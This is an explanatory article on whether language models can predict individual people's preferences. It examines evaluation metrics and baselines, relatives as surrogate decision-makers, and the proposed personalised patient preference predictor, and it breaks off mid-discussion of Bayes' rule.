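# Can language models trained on text predict individual people's preferences?

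## What it means to predict one person's preferences

A language model is a computer program that estimates what text is likely to follow a given passage. Large language models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers in psychology, marketing and political science also use them to guess how whole populations or particular people would answer questions. For one person, the question might be how a survey respondent feels about gun control or whether a customer would buy a product. Some medical ethicists want to use them to predict which treatment an unconscious patient would have chosen.

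A model can correctly predict a person's preference for two reasons. It may have information about the person and use it, or it may give the answer that most people give, which will often be correct. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing something about how the models learn and how researchers score them.

### From predicting text to predicting an answer

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the first stage of training, pre-training, in which developers start with a model whose internal numbers, its weights, are random and run it through a vast collection of documents, usually from the internet. The model's task is next-token prediction, which means assigning a probability to every token that might come next at each point in a document. The training procedure adjusts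 the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of 4.6.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives the solution that would make the total penalty as small as possible:

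probability of a token after a context = (times the token follows that context in the training text) ÷ (times the context occurs)

Suppose the words "I would rather die at" occurred 1,000 times in the training text and "home" came next 800 times. Given only this phrase, the ideal model would assign "home" a probability of 0.8, which is its frequency across everyone who wrote the phrase. The model's prediction can reflect a particular writer only through what the preceding text reveals about them.

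Most long passages occur only once in any collection, so a useful model can't rely on such counts alone and has to generalise from similar passages. When Izzo compared a family of open models with the counts, the models' predictions matched them almost perfectly for about a fifth of the sampled contexts and diverged widely for many others. Some of this generalising is about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that continuing a forum discussion well requires some model of the participants, including their goals, personalities and ways of writing. On their account, a prompt describing a character shifts the model's predictions towards what such a character would write.

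Patterns in data cannot predict everything. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a pet's birthday, which a program cannot learn to tell from a photograph, however many pictures of cats and dogs it is trained on, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Some preferences may be just as unpredictable, though others plainly are not. For example, knowing how often a person attends religious services helps predict their view of abortion, but probably helps very little in predicting whether they like coriander.

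Fine-tuning is further training, after pre-training, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and researchers who study human behaviour use it to train models on people's survey answers.

### Getting a person into the model

An ordinary chatbot produces a probable response to a question. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalised chatbot as one that produces a probable response given both the question and a body of data about one user. The practical problem is how to give the model that data.

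One way to predict a person's preferences is to give the model a prompt that contains both the question and a description of the person, called a persona. The persona can be a line of demographics or far longer. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used the full transcript of a two-hour interview and instructed the model to imitate the interviewee. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used a person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, about 128,000 characters of text. They call the result a digital twin, a model that has detailed data about one real person and answers as that person would.

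A prompt can also include examples of the behaviour the researcher wants to predict, such as a person's ratings of twenty films, followed by the title of a twenty-first. Examples and descriptions overlap, since old survey answers can serve as either. The distinction matters less than how closely the examples resemble the new question; film ratings, for instance, are good evidence of what a person will think of another film.

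Unlike either of these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Liu and colleagues distinguish systems that train one shared add-on for all users from systems that train a separate small add-on for each user. A shared add-on trained on thousands of people's answers may mostly learn what people in general say. It helps predict one person's preferences only to the extent that it makes the model better at using information about that person.

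### Preferences, values and choices

"Preference" can refer to several things that don't always match. Strictly, a preference ranks options, as when a patient would rather go home than have another operation. A value, such as staying independent or living to see a grandchild born, is a more general standard by which someone judges many options. Values help explain preferences but don't determine them, since two people who both value independence may disagree about whether a risky operation would help them keep it.

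Predicting what a person says they would choose is different from predicting what they do. A stated choice is the option a person picks when a questionnaire describes a hypothetical case, and a real choice is what the person does when the consequences will follow. Most tests of language models use stated choices. Peng and colleagues, for instance, asked people how willing they would be to share an article and how likely they would be to apply for a job. Park and colleagues also included economic games with money at stake, which are real choices, though small ones. For patients who can no longer decide, there is usually no real choice to compare with the prediction, so researchers have to rely on what people say they would want. Success at predicting questionnaire answers is therefore evidence about behavior only if the two agree.

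### Four people and three questions

Suppose that four people rate, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), how much they would want three treatments.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dan | Question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pain relief | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Feeding tube | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second operation | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Each answer is the sum of the question's average and the person's deviation from it. On the feeding tube, where the average is 2, Ben's answer is 2 − 1 and Cara's is 2 + 1. Their deviations are the same on the operation. Ben wants less done than the others and Cara wants more, and a doctor treating them would need to know this.

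Now take a predictor that ignores all this and answers 6, 2 and 4 for everybody. A common measure of success is range-scaled accuracy:

range-scaled accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ width of the answer scale)

A scale from 1 to 7 has a width of 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. In the table, the predictor is off by one point on six of the twelve answers and right on the other six, so its mean error is 0.5 and its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.917.

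That sounds excellent, partly because even uninformed guesses score high on this measure. Peng and colleagues found that random answers scored 0.629 across their outcomes. If people's true answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, a predictor that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75.

A correlation can also mislead, depending on which of two ways it is computed. The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation across questions measures whether the predictions for one person are high where that person's answers are high. For the constant predictor, it is 0.98 for Ann and Cara and 0.99 for Ben and Dan. All four people, like nearly everyone, want pain relief more than a feeding tube, so all four correlations reflect the same shared preference.

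For a single question, a correlation across people measures how well the predictions order respondents from low answers to high. The constant predictor gives everyone the same prediction, so it cannot order them. Its correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

The choice between the two correlations makes a large difference. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) computed both for several models. On a set of classic decision problems, most correlations across people were below 0.30, while correlations across questions were medium to large. Peng and colleagues make the same point about the interview study by Park's team, which computed its much higher correlations across questions.

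A predictor can also have low accuracy and still capture how individuals differ. Suppose a second predictor gets every person's deviation from the average right but gets the averages wrong, so that for everyone it is one point too low on pain relief and one point too high on the other two treatments. Its accuracy is 0.833, compared with 0.917 for the constant predictor, and its correlation across questions is also lower for each of the four people. But its correlation across people is 1 on every question. A researcher who looked only at the first two measures would reject the second predictor, even though it is the one that distinguishes Ben from Cara.

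Matching the spread of people's answers also does not show that a model can predict each person's answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that one could take a set of predictions that reproduces a population exactly and randomly reassign them among the people. The population figures would stay the same, but all information about who gave which answer would be lost.

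### The floor and the ceiling

The constant predictor is a case of the average-answer baseline, which predicts the question's average answer for everyone, or the majority answer where the options have no order. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compute this baseline from the other participants' answers only, so that a person's own answer doesn't affect the prediction for that person. This exclusion lowers the accuracy from 0.917 to 0.889 with four people, but makes hardly any difference with two thousand.

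One could object that the baseline has an unfair advantage, because it uses other people's answers to the same question and the language model usually sees none of them. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left majority-answer baselines out of its comparison because such baselines require the held-out answers. The objection is strong if the model is meant to replace a survey that nobody has run, since guessing the average answer without that data is then an achievement. It is much weaker when the claim is about an individual, because saying that a model can predict what Ann wants goes beyond saying that it can predict what people in general want.

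No predictor can be perfect, because people do not always give the same answers themselves. Researchers measure how consistent people are by asking them the same questions twice. Park and colleagues waited two weeks between the two rounds. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the public dataset used to build the twins that Peng and colleagues tested, repeats a set of experiments in its fourth wave for the same purpose. The resulting limit on accuracy is the retest ceiling.

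Many studies report a model's accuracy divided by people's own retest accuracy. Park and colleagues built agents that chose the same option as the participant on 68.85% of questions from a long-running American social survey. The participants matched their own earlier choices 81.25% of the time, so the agents' normalised accuracy was 0.85 (68.85 ÷ 81.25).

The division is meant to avoid penalizing a model for people's inconsistency. But it multiplies every predictor's score by the same factor, including predictors that use no information about the person. Choosing at random among the options on that survey would be right 27.03% of the time, which becomes 0.33 after the division. Suppose Ann and the others had a retest accuracy of 0.95. The constant predictor's 0.917 would become 0.965, and a writer could easily claim that it knew the four of them almost as well as they knew themselves. Ahn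 and colleagues found a similar result in real data, where the average-answer baseline reached 92.6% of retest accuracy on *Twin-2K-500*.

Normalised accuracy is less informative than the share of the gap between the baseline and retest accuracy that a model closes. With a baseline of 0.917 and a retest accuracy of 0.95, a model that scores 0.93 has a normalised accuracy of 0.98 but closes only about 40% of the gap.

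Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the deviations directly. They subtract the question average from each answer and each prediction, correlate the two sets of differences across all pairs of person and question, and square the result. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in personal deviations that the predictions account for, allowing for a simple rescaling. Predicting only the question average earns no credit, though a constant shift in all the predictions for a question can still lower the score.

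This measure has its own retest ceiling. Part of each deviation is stable and part is noise, such as a passing mood or a slip in reading the question. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the two sets of answers agree only through the stable part, and the correlation between their deviations equals the stable part's share of the variance. Ahn and colleagues put that share at about three fifths in their data. If the retest correlation is 0.64, a perfect prediction of the stable part would explain 64% of the variance, which gives a correlation of 0.80, the square root of 0.64. The person's own earlier answers correlate at only 0.64 because they contain noise too, so a normalised accuracy of 1 is not a strict maximum. A retest after a few weeks also doesn't show that a wish would stay the same through ten years or a serious illness.

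Evidence that a language model can predict an individual's preferences must show that the model beats the average-answer baseline. It must also show how much of the stable variation between people the model captures.

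## The standard to beat in medicine: relatives and population statistics

Hospitals already depend on predictions of what individual people would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) estimates that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults cannot decide for themselves when a key treatment decision comes up. Somebody else, usually a relative, then has to work out what the patient would choose. A computer program that took over this task would have to do better than both the relatives and the average-answer baseline, which here means assuming that each patient wants what most people want.

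### Substituted judgment and how researchers test it

Medical ethicists call the person who decides for a patient who can't a surrogate. Some patients name one in advance, and for the rest, most American states set an order of priority among relatives. The surrogate's task is substituted judgment, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. Funer and Hempeler place this standard second in a widely accepted hierarchy. The patient's expressed wishes come first, ideally in a written advance directive. If nobody knows the patient's wishes or values, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests. Many patients never write a directive, and those who do often write one too vague to settle the decision at hand.

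Substituted judgment is a prediction, so researchers can score it by studying patients who are still able to answer for themselves. The patient reads an imaginary scenario and says whether they would want a treatment. The surrogate reads the same scenario separately and predicts the patient's answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives an example in which the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, needs a machine to breathe and is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops.

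The same article summarises a systematic review of 16 such studies, in which surrogates predicted the patient's wish correctly about 68% of the time. The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment.

Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed treatment wishes with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. Letting patients choose their surrogate and having them discuss their wishes are the two remedies that people most often recommend. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than relatives.

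The evidence on whether discussion makes surrogates more accurate is less settled than the other results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies whose scenarios involve cognitive impairment and reports a median agreement between surrogates and patients of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked about the patient's wishes beforehand were markedly more accurate. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. Both studies are small, and families who talk about dying may differ from other families in many ways, but a conversation that conveys the right information could plausibly help.

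### Agreement that requires no knowledge of the patient

A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the patients agreed with one another. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered four stroke scenarios, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. In the first scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 96% of surrogates predicted correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so anyone who answered "drug" for every patient would have scored 97.5%. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted this.

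The researchers also reported a statistic that corrects for this, Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the answers would match if someone shuffled the surrogates among the patients. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so shuffled pairs would still match 95.1% of the time. The real pairs matched 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than shuffling. This was the highest kappa of the four scenarios, and the lowest was −0.02.

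A Swiss survey shows the same pattern in older couples. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners had also taken part. Nearly all said they would forgo all life-prolonging measures if an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to make decisions and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain that ability. The table compares surrogates with a predictor that always gives the most common answer.

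| Decision | Most common wish | Accuracy of always predicting it | Accuracy of surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | Drug | 97.5% | 96% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a procedure to remove the clot | Drug | 90.5% | 87% |
| Clot-dissolving drug or a place in a standard randomised trial | Drug | 78.5% | 74% |
| Life-prolonging measures when recovery is unlikely | Forgo them | 94.6% | 81.3% |

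The Swiss partners could answer that they had no idea, and about a tenth did. Leaving out those answers raises their accuracy to roughly 91%, still below 94.6%. On all four questions, a doctor would have made fewer mistakes by assuming the most common wish than by relying on the relative.

Most people answer these questions the same way, which makes the baseline of always guessing the most common answer hardest to beat. When people split evenly, that guess is right only half the time, and a relative has more room to improve on it. A doctor who always assumes the most common wish will also be wrong about every patient who wants something else, and those are the patients for whom knowing the individual matters.

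### Where relatives' predictions come from

Relatives seem to rely heavily on what they would want themselves. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, recruited 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children at a hospital in Riyadh. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by how much they mattered to them, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking but only 0.42 with the relative's. Controlling for the predictor's own ranking reduced the second correlation to 0.26. Even that may partly reflect priorities that most people share, because it is a correlation across statements.

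The participants' confidence as surrogates was a poor indicator of their accuracy. They rated it 3.35 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, with spouses the most confident and siblings the least. But when asked which treatment outcomes the other person would find unacceptable, siblings were right 67% of the time, spouses 55%, and parents and children 35%. Each group had 30 pairs and the average age was 35, so the exact order may not hold among elderly patients.

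Family members often agree, so guessing a relative's wishes from one's own is reasonable, but it fails when they disagree. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely set their own aside.

Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises a much larger experiment, which Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues published in October 2026. Nearly 6,000 people each read two cases of an unconscious 85-year-old, one with dementia and one without, and said what the patient's surrogate should choose. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. Respondents favoured it in 39.8% of cases without dementia and 21.5% with dementia. Even when the patient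 had a directive asking for treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points.

The respondents were advising about strangers, so the experiment can't show how far a daughter's knowledge of her father would outweigh her own values. The cases also left out the patient's chance of survival and earlier quality of life, and respondents may have filled those gaps with their own assumptions, as real surrogates often have to.

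### From the majority rule to the patient preference predictor

If relatives predict a patient's wishes no better than the most common answer does, that answer might itself serve as the prediction. Houts and colleagues tested this on elderly outpatients in a 2002 paper subtitled "the majority rules". They used the group's most common wish as the prediction for each patient, and it was about as accurate as the relatives' predictions, or more accurate.

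Shalowitz and colleagues developed the idea into what they called a population-based treatment indicator. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics, for example that he is a well-educated man of 70 with pneumonia and severe Alzheimer's disease. The program would look up what similar people say they want in that situation and return a percentage. Nobody had collected the data for this, so the team wrote a single rule based on existing opinion surveys.

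The surveys suggested that people accept most treatments if they expect to return to a tolerable state and refuse most if they don't. They also suggested that most Americans regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many people would accept life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of a tolerable outcome. The rule therefore predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

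The rule was tested on life-saving scenarios from the surrogate studies, using only those with data on both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted the treatment. If 80% of patients refused a treatment and the rule predicted refusal, it scored 80% on that scenario. Overall, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The surrogates scored higher here than in the full review, probably because the selected scenarios were easier and dealt with familiar things such as comas and resuscitation.

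Applying the rule took some judgment, because many scenarios gave no numerical chance of recovery. For these, the prediction was refusal if the wording was negative and acceptance if it was positive. Still, the rule used no information about the patient, not even age. It made the same prediction for everybody in a scenario, so it could not do better than predicting the most common answer. The average-answer baseline must therefore have scored at least 78.5% on these scenarios. The rule came from outside surveys, so unlike the baseline, it did not draw on other people's answers to the test questions.

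Relatives and the rule can score equally well but make different mistakes. The rule is always wrong about patients in the minority, while relatives recognise some of them but misjudge some patients in the majority. Someone with both predictions might do better than someone with only one.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller proposal, the patient preference predictor (PPP). As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would first survey many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about their wishes in hypothetical medical situations. They would then fit a statistical model of how those wishes vary with the other answers, and use it to estimate the probability that a new patient with given characteristics would want a particular treatment. Rid and Wendler had evidence that wishes vary with age, gender, ethnicity, marital status,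 religion, education, occupation and place of residence.

They suggested that doctors and relatives could use the result as one consideration in their discussion, as a default that the surrogate may overrule, or as a stronger default that can be overruled only with compelling evidence about the patient's values. A more recent proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor (P4), would instead adapt a language model to the patient's writing and records.

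### A machine-learning test on resuscitation wishes

The PPP remained a proposal for more than a decade. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) then presented the first proof of concept that uses machine learning. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which also supplied the couples above. The models had to predict whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped.

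None of the three models is a language model. Each learned to predict the answer to this one question from other items in the survey, so it cannot use a patient's letters or make predictions about a treatment outside its training data. *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, describes their inputs. The demographic model used facts such as age, sex, education, language and number of children. The clinical model added information that a hospital record might hold, including illnesses, smoking, body mass index and vaccinations. The personalised model added how much people cared about not being a burden, not dying alone and having physical contact, as well as how often they prayed and how lonely or extroverted they were.

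Starke and colleagues used fivefold cross-validation: they divided the participants into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models did better than the participants' partners, about 800 of whom also took part. The podcast gives rounded scores of about 58% for the partners, above 60% for the demographic model and above 70% for the personalised one.

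The missing comparison is with predicting the most common answer for everyone. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that 65.2% of 1,469 respondents to the Swiss survey, all aged 58 or over, wanted resuscitation. Among the 667 people in the study of couples, 63.3% did. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 65% of the time, which is also more accurate than the partners were. The best model was about five percentage points more accurate than that, so it avoided roughly one in six of the errors that would result from always predicting "yes". The samples overlap but are not identical, so the true gain could be a point or two larger or smaller.

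The personal data can account for only part of this gain. Based on the rounded scores, clinical and personal information together added at most about ten points to the demographic model, or about five if that model did at least as well as always predicting "yes". The researchers found that demographic variables influenced the predictions most, ahead of medical history and values.

We should expect only a small gain in accuracy even from characteristics that clearly matter. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 people want resuscitation, including only 135 of the 300 oldest. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right for 650 people. Predicting "no" for the oldest and "yes" for everyone else would be right for 680 (165 of the oldest and 515 of the others). Using age adds only three percentage points, even though 45% of the oldest want resuscitation compared with 74% of the others. If 55% of the oldest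 had wanted it, the best prediction would have been "yes" for both groups, and knowing their age would not have improved accuracy. It would still have improved the probabilities, and a doctor may well want to know whether a patient's chance of refusing is 26% or 45%.

The partners' score also depends on how non-answers are counted. In the study of couples, 27.3% of respondents wrongly predicted their partner's wish about resuscitation, and others said they had no idea. If about 58% were right, as in the sample that Starke and colleagues used, then about 15% made no prediction, and those who did were right around 68% of the time. That is only two or three points below the best model, so the model's advantage over partners seems to come largely from always giving an answer. Always giving an answer is useful in an emergency, but it is different from predicting a patient's wishes more accurately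 than a husband or wife who also gives one.

### What the stated wish is worth

All these scores rest on the assumption that people's answers to hypothetical questions show what they want. People often answer without knowing much about the treatment. In the 2023 Swiss study, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital has less than a one-in-four chance of surviving to discharge. The actual chance in Switzerland is below 8%. After adjustment for background and health, those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. The question also offered no alternative such as comfort care, and Meier, Vilpert and colleagues suspect that some people agreed to resuscitation because refusing it sounded like being abandoned.

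An experiment also suggests that knowing the odds makes patients less likely to want resuscitation, and that the difference isn't just due to the kind of people who know them. In *A randomized trial of shared decision-making in code status discussions*, Swiss doctors asked hospital patients whether they wanted resuscitation, and in one group they also discussed the likely outcomes. In the comparison group, 37.2% chose not to have it. Patients in the discussion group were 1.37 times as likely to make that choice, which would be about half of them, and they were less uncertain about their decision. A predictor trained on answers given without this discussion would learn patients' less informed wishes, and would score well for predicting them.

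Patients' wishes for end-of-life care also change over time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues in which only about 70% of these wishes were stable. Some of the changes are presumably noise, but others are sincere, because people who have lived with an illness may judge it differently from those who only imagine it. Asking patients the same questions again doesn't show which changes are noise and which are sincere.

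Because people's preferences change, even a perfect record of their past preferences can predict later ones only so well. Suppose that 65% of people want a treatment this year and 65% want it in three years, but that 30% of all people change their minds in between, half in each direction. A person's earlier answer would then predict the later one 70% of the time, only five points better than saying "yes" for everyone. The earlier answer would still be useful, because 57% of those who first refused would refuse the second time, compared with 23% of those who first accepted.

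## The proposed patient predictor and the dispute over next-token prediction

Some ethicists object to the patient preference predictor (PPP) because they think a decision about one person should rest on that person's own values, not other people's. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Their example is S, a married woman of 26 who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A PPP might show that most young women with her background would not want this, while a P4 trained on her own writing and past decisions might correctly predict that she would.

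### What the P4 would do

Developers would make a P4 by fine-tuning a language model on text by or about the patient. The proposal lists five versions, which developers could combine.

| Source of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| The person's writing and recorded behaviour | Emails, blog posts, transcribed talks with doctors, past treatment decisions |
| Direct answers about treatment | Questionnaires or interviews during a check-up |
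| Choices between invented options | A game-like app that makes the user trade one value against another |
| Answers from people close to the patient | What relatives believe the patient would want |
| Any of the above, with a different starting model | A model already trained on population surveys or health records |

In fine-tuning, the model goes through the text several times, and developers could run more passes over the health records than over the shopping history to give the health records more influence on the model. A doctor or relative would then describe the patient's condition and ask what the patient would want. The P4 should also predict how certain the patient would be, and how much say the patient would want the family to have.

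Nobody had built the proposed patient predictor as of 2024. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues were still working on a prototype (*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026). The proposal therefore relies on a general inference about language models. Earp and colleagues write that "the primary function of LLMs is prediction" and that, given good and relevant data, the models should on the face of it be able to predict medical preferences too. They call this a key assumption that future work has to confirm.

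Proponents of the patient predictor support it by analogy. Language models can predict people's film ratings from a few examples, and their answers to one survey from their answers to another. A model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave answers to new questions that convincingly resembled his. But Dennett wrote whole books setting out his opinions, and few patients have written at such length about whether they would want a feeding tube.

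The proposal also sets a low target for a P4. Relatives were right about 68% of the time in the studies of surrogates, but the proposal puts their accuracy near chance and concludes that a P4 would need to be only somewhat better. A P4 would also have to beat the average-answer baseline.

### Sharadin's objection

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin rejected the inference within months, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*. Sharadin points out that climate models are also built to make predictions, yet nobody thinks that good data would enable one to predict medical preferences. A model can be excellent at predicting one kind of thing and useless at predicting another, and more data cannot always fix that. Developers train language models to predict the next token, and Sharadin sees no reason to expect this training to produce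 a predictor of treatment wishes, even after fine-tuning.

This seems right as a reply to the inference as Earp and colleagues state it, because a model's ability to predict one thing doesn't show that it can predict another. But the comparison proves less about language models than it first appears to, since a language model can take in a patient's emails and give an answer about a feeding tube, and a climate model can't. The defenders need the narrower premise that what people write carries information about what they would choose, and that a model learns to use that information by learning to predict text. There are arguments for and against that premise.

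### How predicting text could reveal the writer

People write most text, and what they write depends on what they believe and want. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can therefore reduce its errors by inferring what the writer believes and wants. For example, continuing the phrase "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" requires some idea of what else someone with this belief would believe.

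Andreas tested the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small model to predict them, without telling it who wrote what. A simple classifier could identify the type of writer 98% of the time from the model's internal state at the fifth token.

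That may be the best possible result. Suppose that each statement is one token and that the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will then draw all five statements from the same set one time in 16, and will look like someone with narrower beliefs. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even a perfect reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

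Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment with real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit inside the model came to track whether a review was favourable and predicted whether its rating was high or low with 92% accuracy, although the model had never seen a rating. So a model can learn to detect at least one kind of preference from text alone, though this kind is easy to detect because liking or disliking a product affects nearly every sentence of a review.

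The mathematics of this kind of inference comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" goes on to "Polish", although nobody trained it to do this exercise. On their account, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the format of a short biography, and the model has learned to infer it:

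probability of an answer = sum over all concepts of (probability of the concept given the prompt) × (probability of the answer given the concept and the prompt)

If "concept" means "kind of person", the formula describes personalised prediction. As the prompt includes more examples, the weight on the right concept approaches 1 and the prediction becomes as good as it can be. Xie and colleagues prove this for artificial documents, assuming that the model fits its training text perfectly and that the right concept is among those it was trained on. The right concept must also be distinguishable, meaning that the examples are more probable under it than under any other concept, by enough to outweigh the error caused by prompts not looking like ordinary documents.

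That last condition matters a great deal for the P4. If two patients write in the same way about work, family and politics, and differ only in whether they would accept a feeding tube, no number of their emails would allow a model to predict which of them would accept it.

Researchers also dispute whether real models reason this way. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of its possible estimates after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely each is. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a team that found language models violating this rule and concluded that the models' learning from prompts is not Bayesian.

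A more direct test uses a task from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025). A simulated traveller chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, using fixed weights for price, duration, stops and departure time that are hidden from the model. In each round, the model recommends a flight and then sees which one the traveller chose. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small open model from 2024, with an ideal Bayesian recommender. The version without special training agreed with the ideal recommender about a third of the time, which is no better than chance. Fine-tuning on the travellers' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the ideal recommender's suggestions, including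 its uncertain early guesses, raised it to 84%.

Learning to predict text had not been enough for this model to infer preferences from choices, which is what Sharadin would expect. But an argument about the training task matters less if developers can add a better task, as they could here. The fine-tuning in the basic P4 is different because it trains the model to continue the patient's emails and never corrects its predictions about choices. Much larger models may also do better without any special training.

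### Why the training may pass over treatment wishes

Next-token prediction trains a model to predict what people write, which can differ from what they would choose. After visiting a nursing home, someone may write to a friend, "If I ever get like that, just shoot me." A perfect model of this person's writing would predict such remarks, but the person might still accept antibiotics for pneumonia at 85.

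Ordinary writing also rarely mentions treatment decisions, and even more rarely connects them to the rest of a person's life. To learn how a taste for risky sports relates to wishes about resuscitation, a model needs text in which the same people reveal both. Models process each document separately in training, and few documents cover both topics. Some memoirs, patient forums and long interviews do, but the people in them are not a random sample of patients.

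Even when a person states a wish, learning it barely reduces a model's training error. Suppose a woman's emails run to 100,000 tokens with an average penalty of 2 per token, or 200,000 in total. In one email she writes that she would never want a feeding tube, and only the word "never" depends on her view. A model that hasn't learned her view gives that word a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69, while a model that has learned it gives 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. Learning her view therefore reduces the total penalty by 0.58, or about three millionths. If she ends 500 of her emails with "Cheers", the same reduction on each one would come to about 290.

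A model might still learn the wish. Training can pick up details that hardly affect the total error, and pre-training covers so many writers that a pattern that does little to help predict one person's emails may recur thousands of times. Radford's model learned to track whether reviewers were pleased without being explicitly trained to do so. Still, the calculation suggests that fine-tuning on a personal archive will mostly teach a model how the person writes.

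### How much evidence it takes to change a prediction

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people want a treatment and 300 don't, and that a patient once wrote bitterly about a relative's long death in intensive care. Suppose also that 20% of the people who want the treatment have written something similar, compared with 40% of those who don't. That is 140 people who want the treatment and 120 who don't, so 54% of the people who wrote something similar want it. The patient's writing lowers the estimated probability that they want the treatment from 70% to 54%, but the best prediction is still "yes".

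Now suppose that only 10% of those who want the treatment have written such a thing. That makes 70 people against 120, so 37% of them want it and the best prediction becomes "no". Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that is easier to reuse:

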